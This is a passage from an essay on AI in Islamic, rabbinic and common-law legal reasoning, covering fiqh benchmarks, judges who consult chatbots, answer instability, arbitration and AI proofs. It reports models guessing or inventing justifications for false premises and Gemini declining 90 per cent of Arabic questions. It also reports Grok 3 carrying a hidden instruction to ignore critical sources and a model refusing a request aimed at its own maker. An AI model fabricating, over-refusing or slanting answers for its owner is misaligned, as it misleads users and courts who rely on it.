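The fall in Arabic matters because Arabic is the language of the sources, but GPT-4o's wrong answers rose only from 17 to 19 per cent. Most of the change was from fully correct to partly correct answers, and the researchers acknowledge that an answer could lose marks for adding relevant but unrequested information. The Arabic answers may therefore have been wordier or less complete more often than they were false.

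GPT-4o and Gemini did much better on Hanafi questions than on Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because there is more Hanafi material online. They also knew the Hanafi school best and had corrected several of its reference answers, so some of the gap may come from mistakes they missed in the reference answers for the other three schools. Such mistakes cannot explain the whole gap, because Fanar, a model designed for Arabic, did no better on Hanafi questions than on Maliki ones.

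Atif and colleagues also tested whether the models would decline to answer when unsure, which they connect to a jurists' proverb that "I don't know" is half of knowledge. For a tenth of the questions, they told the models to admit ignorance at the slightest doubt "or you will go to jail". In Arabic, Gemini declined to answer 90 per cent of the questions and got about 1 per cent wrong. In English, it declined 20 per cent and got 40 per cent wrong, while GPT-4o never declined and got about 45 per cent wrong. With a stricter prompt, which added that the user would go to prison for the model's mistakes, GPT-4o declined 38 per cent of the Arabic questions but still got 30 per cent wrong.

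This part of the test had 48 questions in each language, the same number Malik is said to have faced when he declined 32. Gemini declined about 43 in Arabic, or 90 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in English. It was somewhat less accurate in Arabic, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Malik's admirers praised him for knowing which questions he could not answer. Gemini's refusals do not show that it can identify the questions it cannot answer, because they varied so much with the language used.

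Newer models have done better on other tests. Islamic inheritance law gives fixed shares to relatives. A widow, for instance, receives an eighth of the estate if her husband left children and a quarter if he did not. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested models on 1,000 inheritance questions and found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 scored above 90 per cent, while ALLaM, Fanar, LLaMA and Mistral scored below 50. The weaker models misread the family's situation or applied the wrong rule. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) compared 26 models, and on fiqh Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 83.5. Models still sometimes gave one school's rule when the question asked for another's, and the best score on questions comparing the schools was 76.7 per cent.

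These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4o, because the questions and marking were different. But they make it hard to argue that language models will always be bad at stating what a school holds. AI companies have since released newer models, including those that HalachaBench tested on rabbinic law.

The choice of model matters a great deal. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested nine models on 718 items from seven schools of law. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.1 8B were wrong in more than two-thirds of their answers and invented material in nearly 60 per cent. The benchmark also included questions with false assumptions, such as why Hanafi jurists forbid a woman to marry without her guardian, when they generally allow it. Some leading models corrected such assumptions, while others often accepted them and sometimes made up a justification. People often come to a mufti with a mistaken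 idea of the law, so a mufti who agreed with every questioner would be dangerous even if he had memorised all the books.

### Chains of transmission and grades of certainty

*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* proposes a more systematic way to study such errors, sorting them into six categories that each pair a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known kind of failure in machine learning. It argues that fiqh is a good place to test legal AI because its authenticated chains of transmission, codified schools, formal grades of certainty and institutions with recognised scholarly authority each make a particular kind of mistake easier to see.

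A chain of transmission lets a scholar judge a report by the people who passed it on. A language model has usually been trained on many documents containing the same report and cannot identify which of them its wording came from. It is in a similar position to Ibn Lahi'a, the judge who misread a report he had taken from a book. Developers can partly restore the link to a source by having the model search a collection of texts and cite what it finds. The citation shows that a text exists but, unlike a chain of transmitters, not that anyone reliable vouched for it.

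A model may also mix schools of law, taking a condition from one and an exemption from another, and produce an answer that no jurist in either would accept. The problem is worse for a Shia believer who must follow one particular jurist, because if he acted on a blend of several jurists' rulings, he would not be following any one jurist.

Jurists also distinguish rules that are certain from those that are only probable. The nearest idea in machine learning is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Most chatbots do not state a percentage, and Ahmad points out that an invented answer, a weak hadith and a well-established but disputed opinion may look equally authoritative to the user.

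Better calibration would solve only part of this problem. A model's confidence can be low because it has too little text or because the jurists disagree. In the first case the user should consult other sources, but in the second, another search will find the same disagreement. If al-Ghazali was right that every qualified jurist is correct where no text settles the question, it would even be a mistake to say that one school's view has a 60 per cent chance of being true. A good answer would need to include more than a single confidence figure, so that the user can tell whether the doubt comes from missing text or from disagreement among jurists.

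SheikhGPT shows how easily software can imitate scholarly authority. An ijaza named the teacher who granted it, so people could ask about him. A user of SheikhGPT can judge its authority only by its name and the tone of its answers.

### What better models would not change

Abdel Karim argued that AI would be unfit to issue fatwas, or to choose between jurists' opinions, even if it quoted every jurist correctly. His reason was that a fatwa is personal, so two people who ask the same question may properly receive different answers.

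Part of this is about information. A chatbot can ask whether the user is ill, how much she earns or what her husband actually said, and Atif and colleagues think a competent system would have to. It still could not telephone the husband to hear his side, but a mufti who receives a question by email rarely does so either. This objection is therefore stronger when people can see a local scholar than when their alternative is a mufti they don't know.

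Accountability is harder to provide. Ahmad notes that when a chatbot gives religious guidance, responsibility is divided among developers, institutions, the people who chose the data and the model itself, and the user may have nobody to appeal to. An institution can change this without changing the software. If Dar al-Ifta put its name to Hasin's answers, reviewed complaints and published corrections, it would be answerable to the public, and a woman whom Hasin had wrongly told she was divorced would know whom to blame. This would not satisfy Ayyad's religious requirement, because nobody would have considered her case and accepted responsibility before God for that answer.

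Atif and colleagues also note that ijtihad literally means exerting oneself. According to the hadith about judges, a judge who errs after an honest effort still earns a reward. Software makes no effort in that sense, so it cannot earn the reward. But the reward belongs to the jurist and does nothing for the person who followed his mistake, who has more reason to care how often he is wrong. Atif and colleagues suggest that the engineer's effort might count instead, provided that trained scholars help design and test the system.

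Ayyad's list requires being Muslim, legally accountable and upright, and neither better software nor better institutions could give a program these qualities. Ibn al-Salah required them even of a mujtahid, so he did not treat them merely as signs of learning.

### Access, consistency and control

One argument for AI guidance is that it can help people who have nobody to ask. *Fatwā and AI* lists its advantages as accessibility, consistency and the ability to handle many questions, especially in remote areas, but notes that chatbots lack empathy. Ahmad adds that chatbots lower barriers of language and cost. A convert in a small town who speaks only English may have no mufti to consult, and Atif and colleagues found the models most accurate in English.

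Ayyad's ruling compares AI with a qualified mufti, but this convert's alternatives may be an internet search, a friend's guess or no answer at all. For a simple question, such as what breaks a fast, a good model is probably better than any of these. The risk is that she also asks it whether her marriage is valid and gets an answer in the same confident tone.

Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. It is useful where the answer should be the same for everyone, as with the shares in an inheritance, and it makes favouritism harder. But if a fatwa should depend on the person, as Abdel Karim says, giving everyone the same answer is a fault. Chatbots may not be consistent either. Ahmad warns that systems that adapt to their users may favour views those users already hold. A person can also reword a question until the answer suits him, which is a faster version of going from mufti to mufti in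 search of permission, a practice al-Shatibi condemned.

The officials who warn against these chatbots also have an interest in where Muslims take their questions. Dar al-Ifta is part of the Egyptian state, and every question a Muslim puts to ChatGPT is one its muftis do not answer. Ahmad asks whether state-backed systems will concentrate authority over interpretation. He recalls that Ottoman authorities resisted printing for two centuries, partly because they feared errors in copies of the Quran and partly to protect the prestige of manuscripts. The fear of errors was reasonable, and so are the warnings about chatbots, because some models have done badly in tests. The same tests could show whether Hasin is more accurate than the applications its makers warn against.

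A single official application could also weaken the safeguard Fadel described, laypeople's ability to withdraw their trust from a bad jurist. An Egyptian who distrusts a mufti at Dar al-Ifta can consult another scholar in person or online. If Hasin became the only state-approved source, an Egyptian who distrusted it could turn only to sources without the state's approval.

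## Judges and AI, 2024 to 2026

James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, sank a trampoline into the ground behind a family's house. A girl later hurt herself on it, her family sued, and Snell's insurer refused to pay. His policy covered "landscaping", so the dispute seemed to depend on whether that word includes installing a trampoline. When the case reached a federal appeal court in 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom looked in dictionaries. He later told a panel discussion, reported by Harvard Law School, that they did not show what makes something landscaping. After checking the dictionaries, he and his law clerk, Alana Frederick, tried ChatGPT, at first "for kicks and giggles".

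They asked it, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" It defined landscaping as changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, which is broad enough to include installing a trampoline. Newsom also asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and both answered yes. The answers did not affect the outcome, because the court ruled against Snell for having told the insurer that he did not work on playground equipment. Newsom described the experiment in a concurring opinion, which a judge writes to add his own views while agreeing with the result.

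Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court considered the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching anyone. American sentencing guidelines recommend more prison time if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, ten times each. The answers differed in length and wording, but they mostly described holding someone back by bodily contact or with a device, which would not include pointing a gun. The variation did not trouble him, since people would also word their answers differently. The court still upheld the longer sentence because its precedents treated holding someone at gunpoint as physical restraint, and Newsom agreed with the result.

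Newsom argues that models can show how ordinary people use words because they are trained on a vast range of writing, "from the highest-minded to the lowest". He wants judges to use them alongside dictionaries, but not to ask them how to decide a case, partly because of what he calls the "ick factor". This is close to the line Scheindlin drew between facts and law. How people use a word is a fact that a court can look at evidence of, while the judge decides whether the policy covers the trampoline. But in a case like Snell's, a judge who has accepted a definition of landscaping may have little left to decide. Both sides can also normally challenge evidence in court, whereas Newsom questioned the models in private.

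In 2025 three judges in Washington, DC, disagreed about a similar experiment in *Ross v. United States*, a case about cruelty to a dog. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day (37°C). He cited the answer in his dissent as a sign of what everybody knows. Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the court, rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge. The third judge, John Howard, was hopeful about AI in courts if the courts could deal with security and privacy.

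### Rewording the question

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, call questions like Newsom's "direct queries" and argue that judges should not rely on them. They got chatbots to reverse their answers by making very small changes to his two questions. A judge could make the same changes by accident, or a lawyer on purpose. They suggest that judges instead ask a model for arguments they may have overlooked about a phrase. This is much safer because a judge can assess an argument without trusting its source.

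Waldon and colleagues were trying to flip the answers, so their test does not show how often ordinary rewording would do so. *Prompting from the bench* gives a better idea. It reports a test in which 15 models read 138 short stories about insurance claims and were asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. One version ended "yes or no", another "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered. A reader who understood the story should reach the same conclusion every time. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a story produced the same conclusion in all nine versions. Three models gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question for all 138 stories.

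GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was more consistent than that result suggests. It reached the same conclusion in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the stories. Some of the versions would confuse people too, such as the one that asks whether you disagree that John is not covered. Most of the other models were small, and none had much training beyond learning from text and learning to follow instructions. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument depends on how much text a model has been trained on.

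The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each story. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested from the bench that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English, and the study did this on a smaller scale. GPT-4 came closest, matching the majority on 83 per cent of the stories, but only after the researchers had used the people's answers to set its cut-off between yes and no. A program that always answered "covered" would have scored 61 per cent. In one story, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered.

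Other tests of models from around 2024 found the same kind of instability. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each asking which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes gave different answers to exactly the same question, even with randomness set as low as possible. Carissa Chen, who spoke on the panel with Newsom, put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. She found that an irrelevant remark, such as "Red is the best color in the world", could change a model's answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable.

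Part of this no longer holds for newer models. *Prompting from the bench* describes a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers stayed fairly consistent even if the questions were reworded. They still did not closely match people's answers. Better reasoning may not close that gap, because a model that reasons carefully about an insurance policy may read it more like a lawyer, while ordinary meaning is supposed to be what people who aren't lawyers would understand.

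What the judge would do without the model also matters. *Prompting from the bench* discusses a study by Martínez that used disputes courts had already decided. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of them, and Martínez concluded that models can track what laypeople think at least as well as the court does. An error rate of about one in five is alarming in a measuring instrument, but less so if the alternative is a judge's guess about how other people talk. However, a court that wants to know what ordinary people think could also survey some of them.

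### What would count as a correct answer?

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) separated the instability of models from the question of whether their answers measure what a court wants to know. Even a very stable answer could be worthless if it measures the wrong thing. They re-ran experiments by supporters of AI interpretation and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. They also argued that no experiment could show a model's legal interpretation to be correct, because nobody has access to the true legal meaning to check it against.

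In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well laypeople, lawyers and AI models could infer the effect of a missing contract clause. They hid one clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and offered four possible outcomes. One contract was between a rapper and a booking agency. In the described dispute, the rapper slips, falls and cancels a concert, and the question is whether the agency still gets its commission. Under the hidden clause it did, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Laypeople were right 55 per cent of the time and lawyers 59 per cent, while six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 88 per cent. On 119 further contracts, most of which companies had filed in 2026, the same models scored 87 per cent.

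Arbel and Hoffman's study is the strongest evidence so far that models read some legal texts better than lawyers do. But much of the models' success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. When given only the contracts' titles, they still scored 68 per cent. Where a hidden clause departed from the usual terms, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time. People who bargained for something unusual most need a court that reads what they wrote, and the models were least accurate on such contracts. All six models also got the same five contracts wrong, so agreement between two models is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent readers.

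The test works because the parties had written down an answer. In most real disputes over a gap they had not, and sometimes they never agreed on one. In other cases several readings are reasonable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules did not cover a point, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings of the rules, and 22 of the models adopted the majority's reading or one close to it. Someone who consulted only the models would have seen nearly all of them agree and might never have learned that an experienced examiner disagreed.

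### Precedent and sympathy

Deciding a case involves more than interpreting words. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a whole appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed that experiment, had varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges were influenced much more by sympathy than by precedent, while GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, was influenced much more by precedent.

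Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment, about which state's law applies to a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

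Posner questioned whether this was a victory for the models, asking the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If judges get better with experience, and experience teaches them when to bend a rule, a model that reasons like a student still has something to learn. Posner and Saran had Claude write a summary of their paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. The summary takes this view and suggests that AI might suit cases where strict rules are desirable and emotion could cloud judgement. In a bracketed note, Posner and Saran added that they doubted there were many such cases.

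I am less doubtful. Judges may also learn from experience that nobody is likely to catch them favouring the party they like. A defendant whom everyone dislikes has the most to gain from a judge who sticks to the rule. Posner himself points to a gap between how judges explain their decisions and how they reach them. If a judge says openly that a precedent would be cruel in this case, the other side can answer her and a higher court can correct her, but neither can do so if she is moved by a defendant's manner and then cites a precedent.

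Strictness is most clearly a merit in a trial judge, who has no authority to overrule a higher court. It can be a fault in the highest court, because some court has to be able to abandon a bad precedent. It is also a fault where the law requires the judge to consider hardship, as it often does in sentencing. In such cases, a model that dismisses sympathy even when told to consider it would be failing to follow the law.

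### Who controls the model

*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects to private companies' control over how a model answers, rather than to inaccuracy. A company can change the answers without telling anyone. After training a model on an enormous body of text, the company trains it further on a much smaller set of examples to make it polite and helpful, so its language no longer simply reflects the original text. Companies also add hidden instructions. Users discovered that xAI had instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owned the company, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. When Curl and colleagues asked an OpenAI model for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, it refused, but it helped when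 they asked the same about Anthropic, a competitor.

Defenders of AI compare it to a law clerk, since nobody objects when a clerk drafts a judge's opinion. Curl and colleagues reply that judges choose and supervise their clerks, and would not accept one who took instructions from OpenAI. Publishers control dictionaries too, but a judge cannot ask a dictionary about the trampoline, so she still has to apply the definition herself.

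The answer a judge gets from an AI can depend on which company made it. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a paper from Vanderbilt Law School, reports how models responded when asked whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if he can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. Both correctly calculated how good the offer had to be for breaking the contract to be profitable. They differed on whether people should keep their promises when it costs them money, and a company should not settle that question for a court without anyone noticing.

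Courts could avoid much of this by running their own model, with published training data and fixed settings. That would not remove the problem entirely, because engineers would still make some of the interpretive choices, though they would at least work for the court. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, describe older legal software in which an engineer had to write down in advance whether "No vehicles in the park" covers bicycles. The engineer's decision applied even to a small child's bike, which an official at the gate could have seen was harmless.

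If a model were perfectly accurate, its answers would not be distorted, so neither its instability nor its owner's influence would be a reason to reject them. People would still need some assurance that the company would not change the model later.

### The judge's name on the ruling

Even a perfectly accurate model would be open to one objection, that nobody has appointed it to decide and nobody can hold it to account. A machine's words can still become law. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, recall that in 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance from a 49-word prompt. He did not tell his colleagues, and the council adopted it. The ordinance became law because the council passed it, regardless of who or what had written it. An opinion written by ChatGPT would likewise bind the parties if a judge signed it, but the objection would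 apply if the judge had signed without deciding anything.

Grimmelman and colleagues explain why it matters whether someone did the reasoning behind a judicial opinion, even a persuasive one. People accept a judge's power partly because she has to work from the legal sources to a conclusion, and a well-written opinion used to be a sign that somebody had done that work. A model can produce the opinion without doing it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) gives an example from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT 5.4 usually went through the steps of the court's legal test, but the completeness of its reasoning was almost uncorrelated with whether it predicted the outcome correctly (0.08). When its reasoning was at its best, it predicted outcomes no better than a program that always guessed the most common one.

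Posner's experiments suggest that human judges' stated reasons are not always their real ones either. But a judge's ruling can be appealed, and the judge can be criticised by name and, in extreme cases, removed. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

Courts have begun to write rules on judges' use of AI, and the rules protect different things. Since December 2023, the judiciary in England and Wales has allowed judges to use AI for tasks such as summarising documents, but has advised against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for material issued in their name. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, went further in guidelines that took effect in February 2025, telling its judges not to use generative AI to formulate their reasons or analyse evidence. Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023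 not to use AI to make its decisions without first consulting the public. In the United States, interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns judges against delegating decisions in cases to AI.

The English rule ensures that someone answers for a mistake. It would allow a judge to adopt a model's conclusion and accept the blame for it, although the advice against AI analysis discourages this. The New South Wales rule also requires the judge to do the reasoning. Two American cases from 2025 show why accountability alone may not be enough. Federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew orders full of errors, and later told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI to help draft them. The judges were responsible for the orders throughout, but nobody had checked the drafts properly.

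In a footnote to a February 2026 opinion, a federal appeal court criticised a trial judge's use of AI. Legal Tech Monitor's *In opinion footnote 5th Circuit calls out trial judges AI use* (2026) reports that Judge Edith Jones, quoting Grassley, wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". She added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their judgement to it. That concern applies even if a judge has not done so. The House of Lords reasoned similarly when it set aside Lord Cottenham's ruling because of his canal shares, though it did not believe that they had influenced him.

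### Arbitration by consent

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute choose a private decision-maker and agree to accept the result, so people who want a machine to decide can try agreeing to one. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises their claims, asks them to confirm that the summary is accurate, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it. Such systems may settle disputes faster and much more cheaply, so AI judging could become common in private arbitration before it does in the courts, a possibility that Posner's lecture raised.

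Consent can give a person authority that knowledge alone does not. American courts generally enforce an arbitrator's decision even if he got the law wrong, because the parties agreed to accept his reading. Under a similar rabbinic rule, Mar Zutra did not have to pay for his mistake if the parties had accepted him as their judge. If two builders may settle a dispute by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why they may not use a model, which would at least base its answer on the contract. But they would still depend on a court to make the loser pay if he ignored the result.

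The association's system does not fully test this, because a human has the last word. A party who agreed to a human arbitrator might also receive a decision written by AI. In 2025 a customer of the video game company Valve asked a federal court to cancel an arbitrator's decision, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. If the allegation is true, the customer could fairly complain even about a correct decision, because he had agreed to accept the arbitrator's judgement, not ChatGPT's.

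Arbel and Hoffman propose a more direct form of consent, which they call a "Choice of Model" clause. The contract would name a model, and a court resolving a dispute over a missing or ambiguous term would begin with that model's reading. Before signing, both sides could use the model to see how it would fill each gap, and write in a different term if they disliked the result. If both were content with its answer and left the gap, they would have come close to agreeing to that answer. But one of them may have disliked it and kept quiet to avoid losing the deal. Arbel and Hoffman accept that courts would have to find out which had happened, and that lawyers would disagree about whether keeping quiet for that reason is real consent.

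They also think that a clause naming a model without a version should cover its later versions. The parties would then have to accept the reading of a system that did not exist when they signed, and that its owner could design as it liked. Naming a product is weak evidence that they agreed to this. The law makes people accept rulings from judges who took office after they signed a contract, so nobody has to infer their agreement. Those judges also had to satisfy a government or the public that they were fit to judge, which a company does not have to do for the next version of its model.

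Consent is even weaker when one side writes the contract and the other just clicks to accept it. A bank that chose the model and tested it on its standard terms would know much better than its customers what they had agreed to. Private agreements also cannot settle what a statute or a sentencing rule means for everyone else. Two companies can let a model define "landscaping" in their contract, but they cannot have it decide whether a defendant who pointed a gun at a cashier "physically restrained" the cashier.

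## Which of the traditions' reasons apply to AI

Rabbis, Muslim jurists and common law judges have given six main reasons for not simply letting whoever knows the texts best decide. Someone has to end the dispute. The people bound by a ruling should be able to check its grounds, and someone should be accountable for it. A community needs people who can still do the reasoning themselves. A single mistake should not decide every case. Nobody should judge a case in which they have a stake.

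Some of these reasons may only be precautions against ignorance. We can find out which by asking whether each would still matter if an AI's answers were almost always right.

### Ending disputes

A correct answer does not end a dispute if the loser can go on arguing about it. Gamliel and Lord Halsbury both thought finality was worth some mistaken rulings. Judges who made fewer mistakes would still have needed the last word, so the need for finality does not weaken as AI improves. But the last word does not have to belong to a human, since a legislature could make a model's reading final.

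If a model predicted court rulings almost perfectly, it would probably settle many disputes, but only because a court could still rule on them. Two neighbours quarrelling over a fence, for example, would have little reason to sue if they could both consult the model. Without a court, each neighbour could pick a different model, or reword the question until he liked the answer. Somebody with authority over both would then have to choose the model, the version and the question.

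### Proofs and miracles

Joshua rejected a voice that gave no argument. An AI can give arguments, and in mathematics a computer can check them.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long used it without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (Lausson, 2026) reports that only five physicists could read the proof at first. Everyone else had to trust them, much as a rabbi in another town would have had to trust whoever told him about the carob tree.

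One version of the proof was written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that checks each step and rejects a proof if any step does not follow. Douglas, Gross and three colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the computer settled whether the proof was valid, but they had to ask "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem OpenAI had offered turned out to be slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

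They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the proof relies on. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* made the same complaint about another AI proof, and said that a human who knew the earlier results and left them out would be guilty of malpractice. Lean cannot detect missing credit because it checks only whether each step is valid.

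The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, describes the group's task as interpreting an AI result. This is a good description because the computer had shown that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, and people had to decide whether those definitions match what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. In law, too, a program might prove that a tenant owes rent under a formal version of her lease, but somebody would still have to compare that version with the lease she signed.

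Still, a checkable proof is much better evidence than a miracle. A doubter could not make the heavenly voice repeat itself, but anyone with a suitable computer can check a proof in Lean. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines and volunteers certified it within a day. No human could have read the proof in that time, but people who accept it because of these checks are not deferring to Claude, since they are not taking its word for the result.

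The demand for checkable grounds weakens somewhat as AI improves, because checking an AI that is almost never wrong would turn up few mistakes. It does not disappear, because people can learn how accurate an AI is only by checking its answers, and there is no proof checker like Lean for legal readings. It is enough if some independent person can check the grounds and has a reason to do so. Most people may never check the grounds of a ruling, and a layperson who asked a mufti for his evidence could hardly have assessed it, but a rival mufti could assess it for her, as the other side's lawyer can in court.

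### Models that guess

People who cannot check a model's answer need to know when it is uncertain. Malik's admirers trusted him partly because he declined to answer so many questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures whether they do the same. It takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

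Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on such questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50 per cent of them, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon on 4 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

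Models with greater factual knowledge do not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for factual accuracy on the same test. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) notes that Google's rate rose from 4 per cent with Argon to 11 per cent with the more capable Carbon, which followed about two weeks later.

A rate of 59 per cent means that a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, on 59 per cent of the questions it does not get right. The share of its answers that are wrong can be different. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and answers 59 per cent of the other 40 wrongly. It gives about 24 wrong answers, so about 28 per cent of its answers are wrong. If another model answers only 50 correctly but answers just 11 per cent of the rest wrongly, it gives five or six wrong answers, about 10 per cent of its total. Someone who can look things up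 may prefer the first model because it answers more questions correctly, but someone who has to take the answer on trust should prefer the second.

The test leaves out questions that have become too easy, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models guess on simple ones. Companies have only a modest incentive to lower the rates. In its overall ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives factual accuracy twice as much weight as not guessing.

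### Someone to answer for the ruling

Rabbis and muftis wanted someone to pay for a mistake, correct it, or answer for it before God. Greater accuracy would leave fewer mistakes to correct and make compensation easier. A company whose model hardly ever erred could insure its users cheaply, and they might recover their losses more reliably than from a judge with little money. But anyone harmed by a remaining mistake would need a remedy as much as ever, and no level of accuracy would satisfy Harel, who thinks a rabbi must personally bear the burden of possibly misleading people.

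Abraham might answer that people who insist on having someone to blame will get more incorrect rulings as a result. Human accountability is also weaker than it looks. Common law judges, for instance, generally cannot be sued over their rulings.

This objection is strong where accountability only provides someone to blame, but weaker where it lets the loser appeal or makes the judge more careful. Unlike the women who sat the Rabbinate's exams, an AI cannot answer for its own rulings, so a person or institution must answer for them and have enough control to correct them.

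### Keeping people competent

Al-Juwayni feared the loss of jurists. If we keep jurists to catch AI's mistakes, we need fewer of them as AI makes fewer mistakes. However, those who remain also get less practice, and new lawyers will wonder why they should learn.

The Maharal valued reasoning for its own sake, so greater accuracy does not weaken his view. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum information, gives a modern example. In 2016 he proved a weaker version of a theorem and left the stronger one open, intending to return to it. An OpenAI model later proved the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls that he learned a lot of mathematics by working on the problem and found that he could solve hard problems. "I wouldn't want to trade that experience for anything," he wrote. He had not yet studied the new proof, but presumed it was correct.

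AI companies want to build a superintelligence, which the journalist Sigal Samuel compares to a god, and they accept that they must first make it share human values. In *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (2025), she uses the story of the oven to ask whether anyone should want it even then. If it made every important decision, or people felt they had to follow its better judgement, they would lose the chance to make choices, which she thinks is a large part of what gives life meaning. She borrows the philosopher of religion John Hick's idea that God keeps a certain distance from human affairs so that people can develop their own agency, and perhaps an AI should keep its distance too.

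Her argument gets stronger as AI improves, because people have more reason to follow a better adviser. It also explains why someone might turn down help he knows is good. But the oven story supports it only partly, because the rabbis left Eliezer little room to make his own choices. Keeping a distance also harms some people. The parents of a sick child would object if an AI withheld the diagnosis so that they could develop their agency.

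Samuel's argument is therefore most persuasive about decisions that people value making, such as how to live or what their laws should be. For skills that protect others, teaching hospitals are a better model than distance. Trainee doctors there practise on real patients while an experienced doctor watches.

### Spreading the risk of error

When many judges interpret the same law, they make different mistakes. Suppose 50,000 people apply for a benefit under the same unclear rule. If officials each read the rule for themselves and get it wrong 10 per cent of the time, about 5,000 people get the wrong answer. If a single model handles every application and has a 2 per cent chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of wrong answers is 1,000, but that is an average of a 98 per cent chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 2 per cent chance that all 50,000 do.

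Greater accuracy makes the bad outcome less likely but does not reduce its scale. The outcome may also be harder to notice, because a refused applicant cannot point to a neighbour in the same position who received the money.

The model's mistake is arguably easier to fix, because one correction would put all 50,000 cases right, whereas the officials' 5,000 mistakes are scattered and many would never come to light. This helps if the payments are late and can still be made, but it does little for applicants who have lost their homes in the meantime. In either case, somebody who does not rely on the model must first notice the mistake.

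### Judging one's own cause

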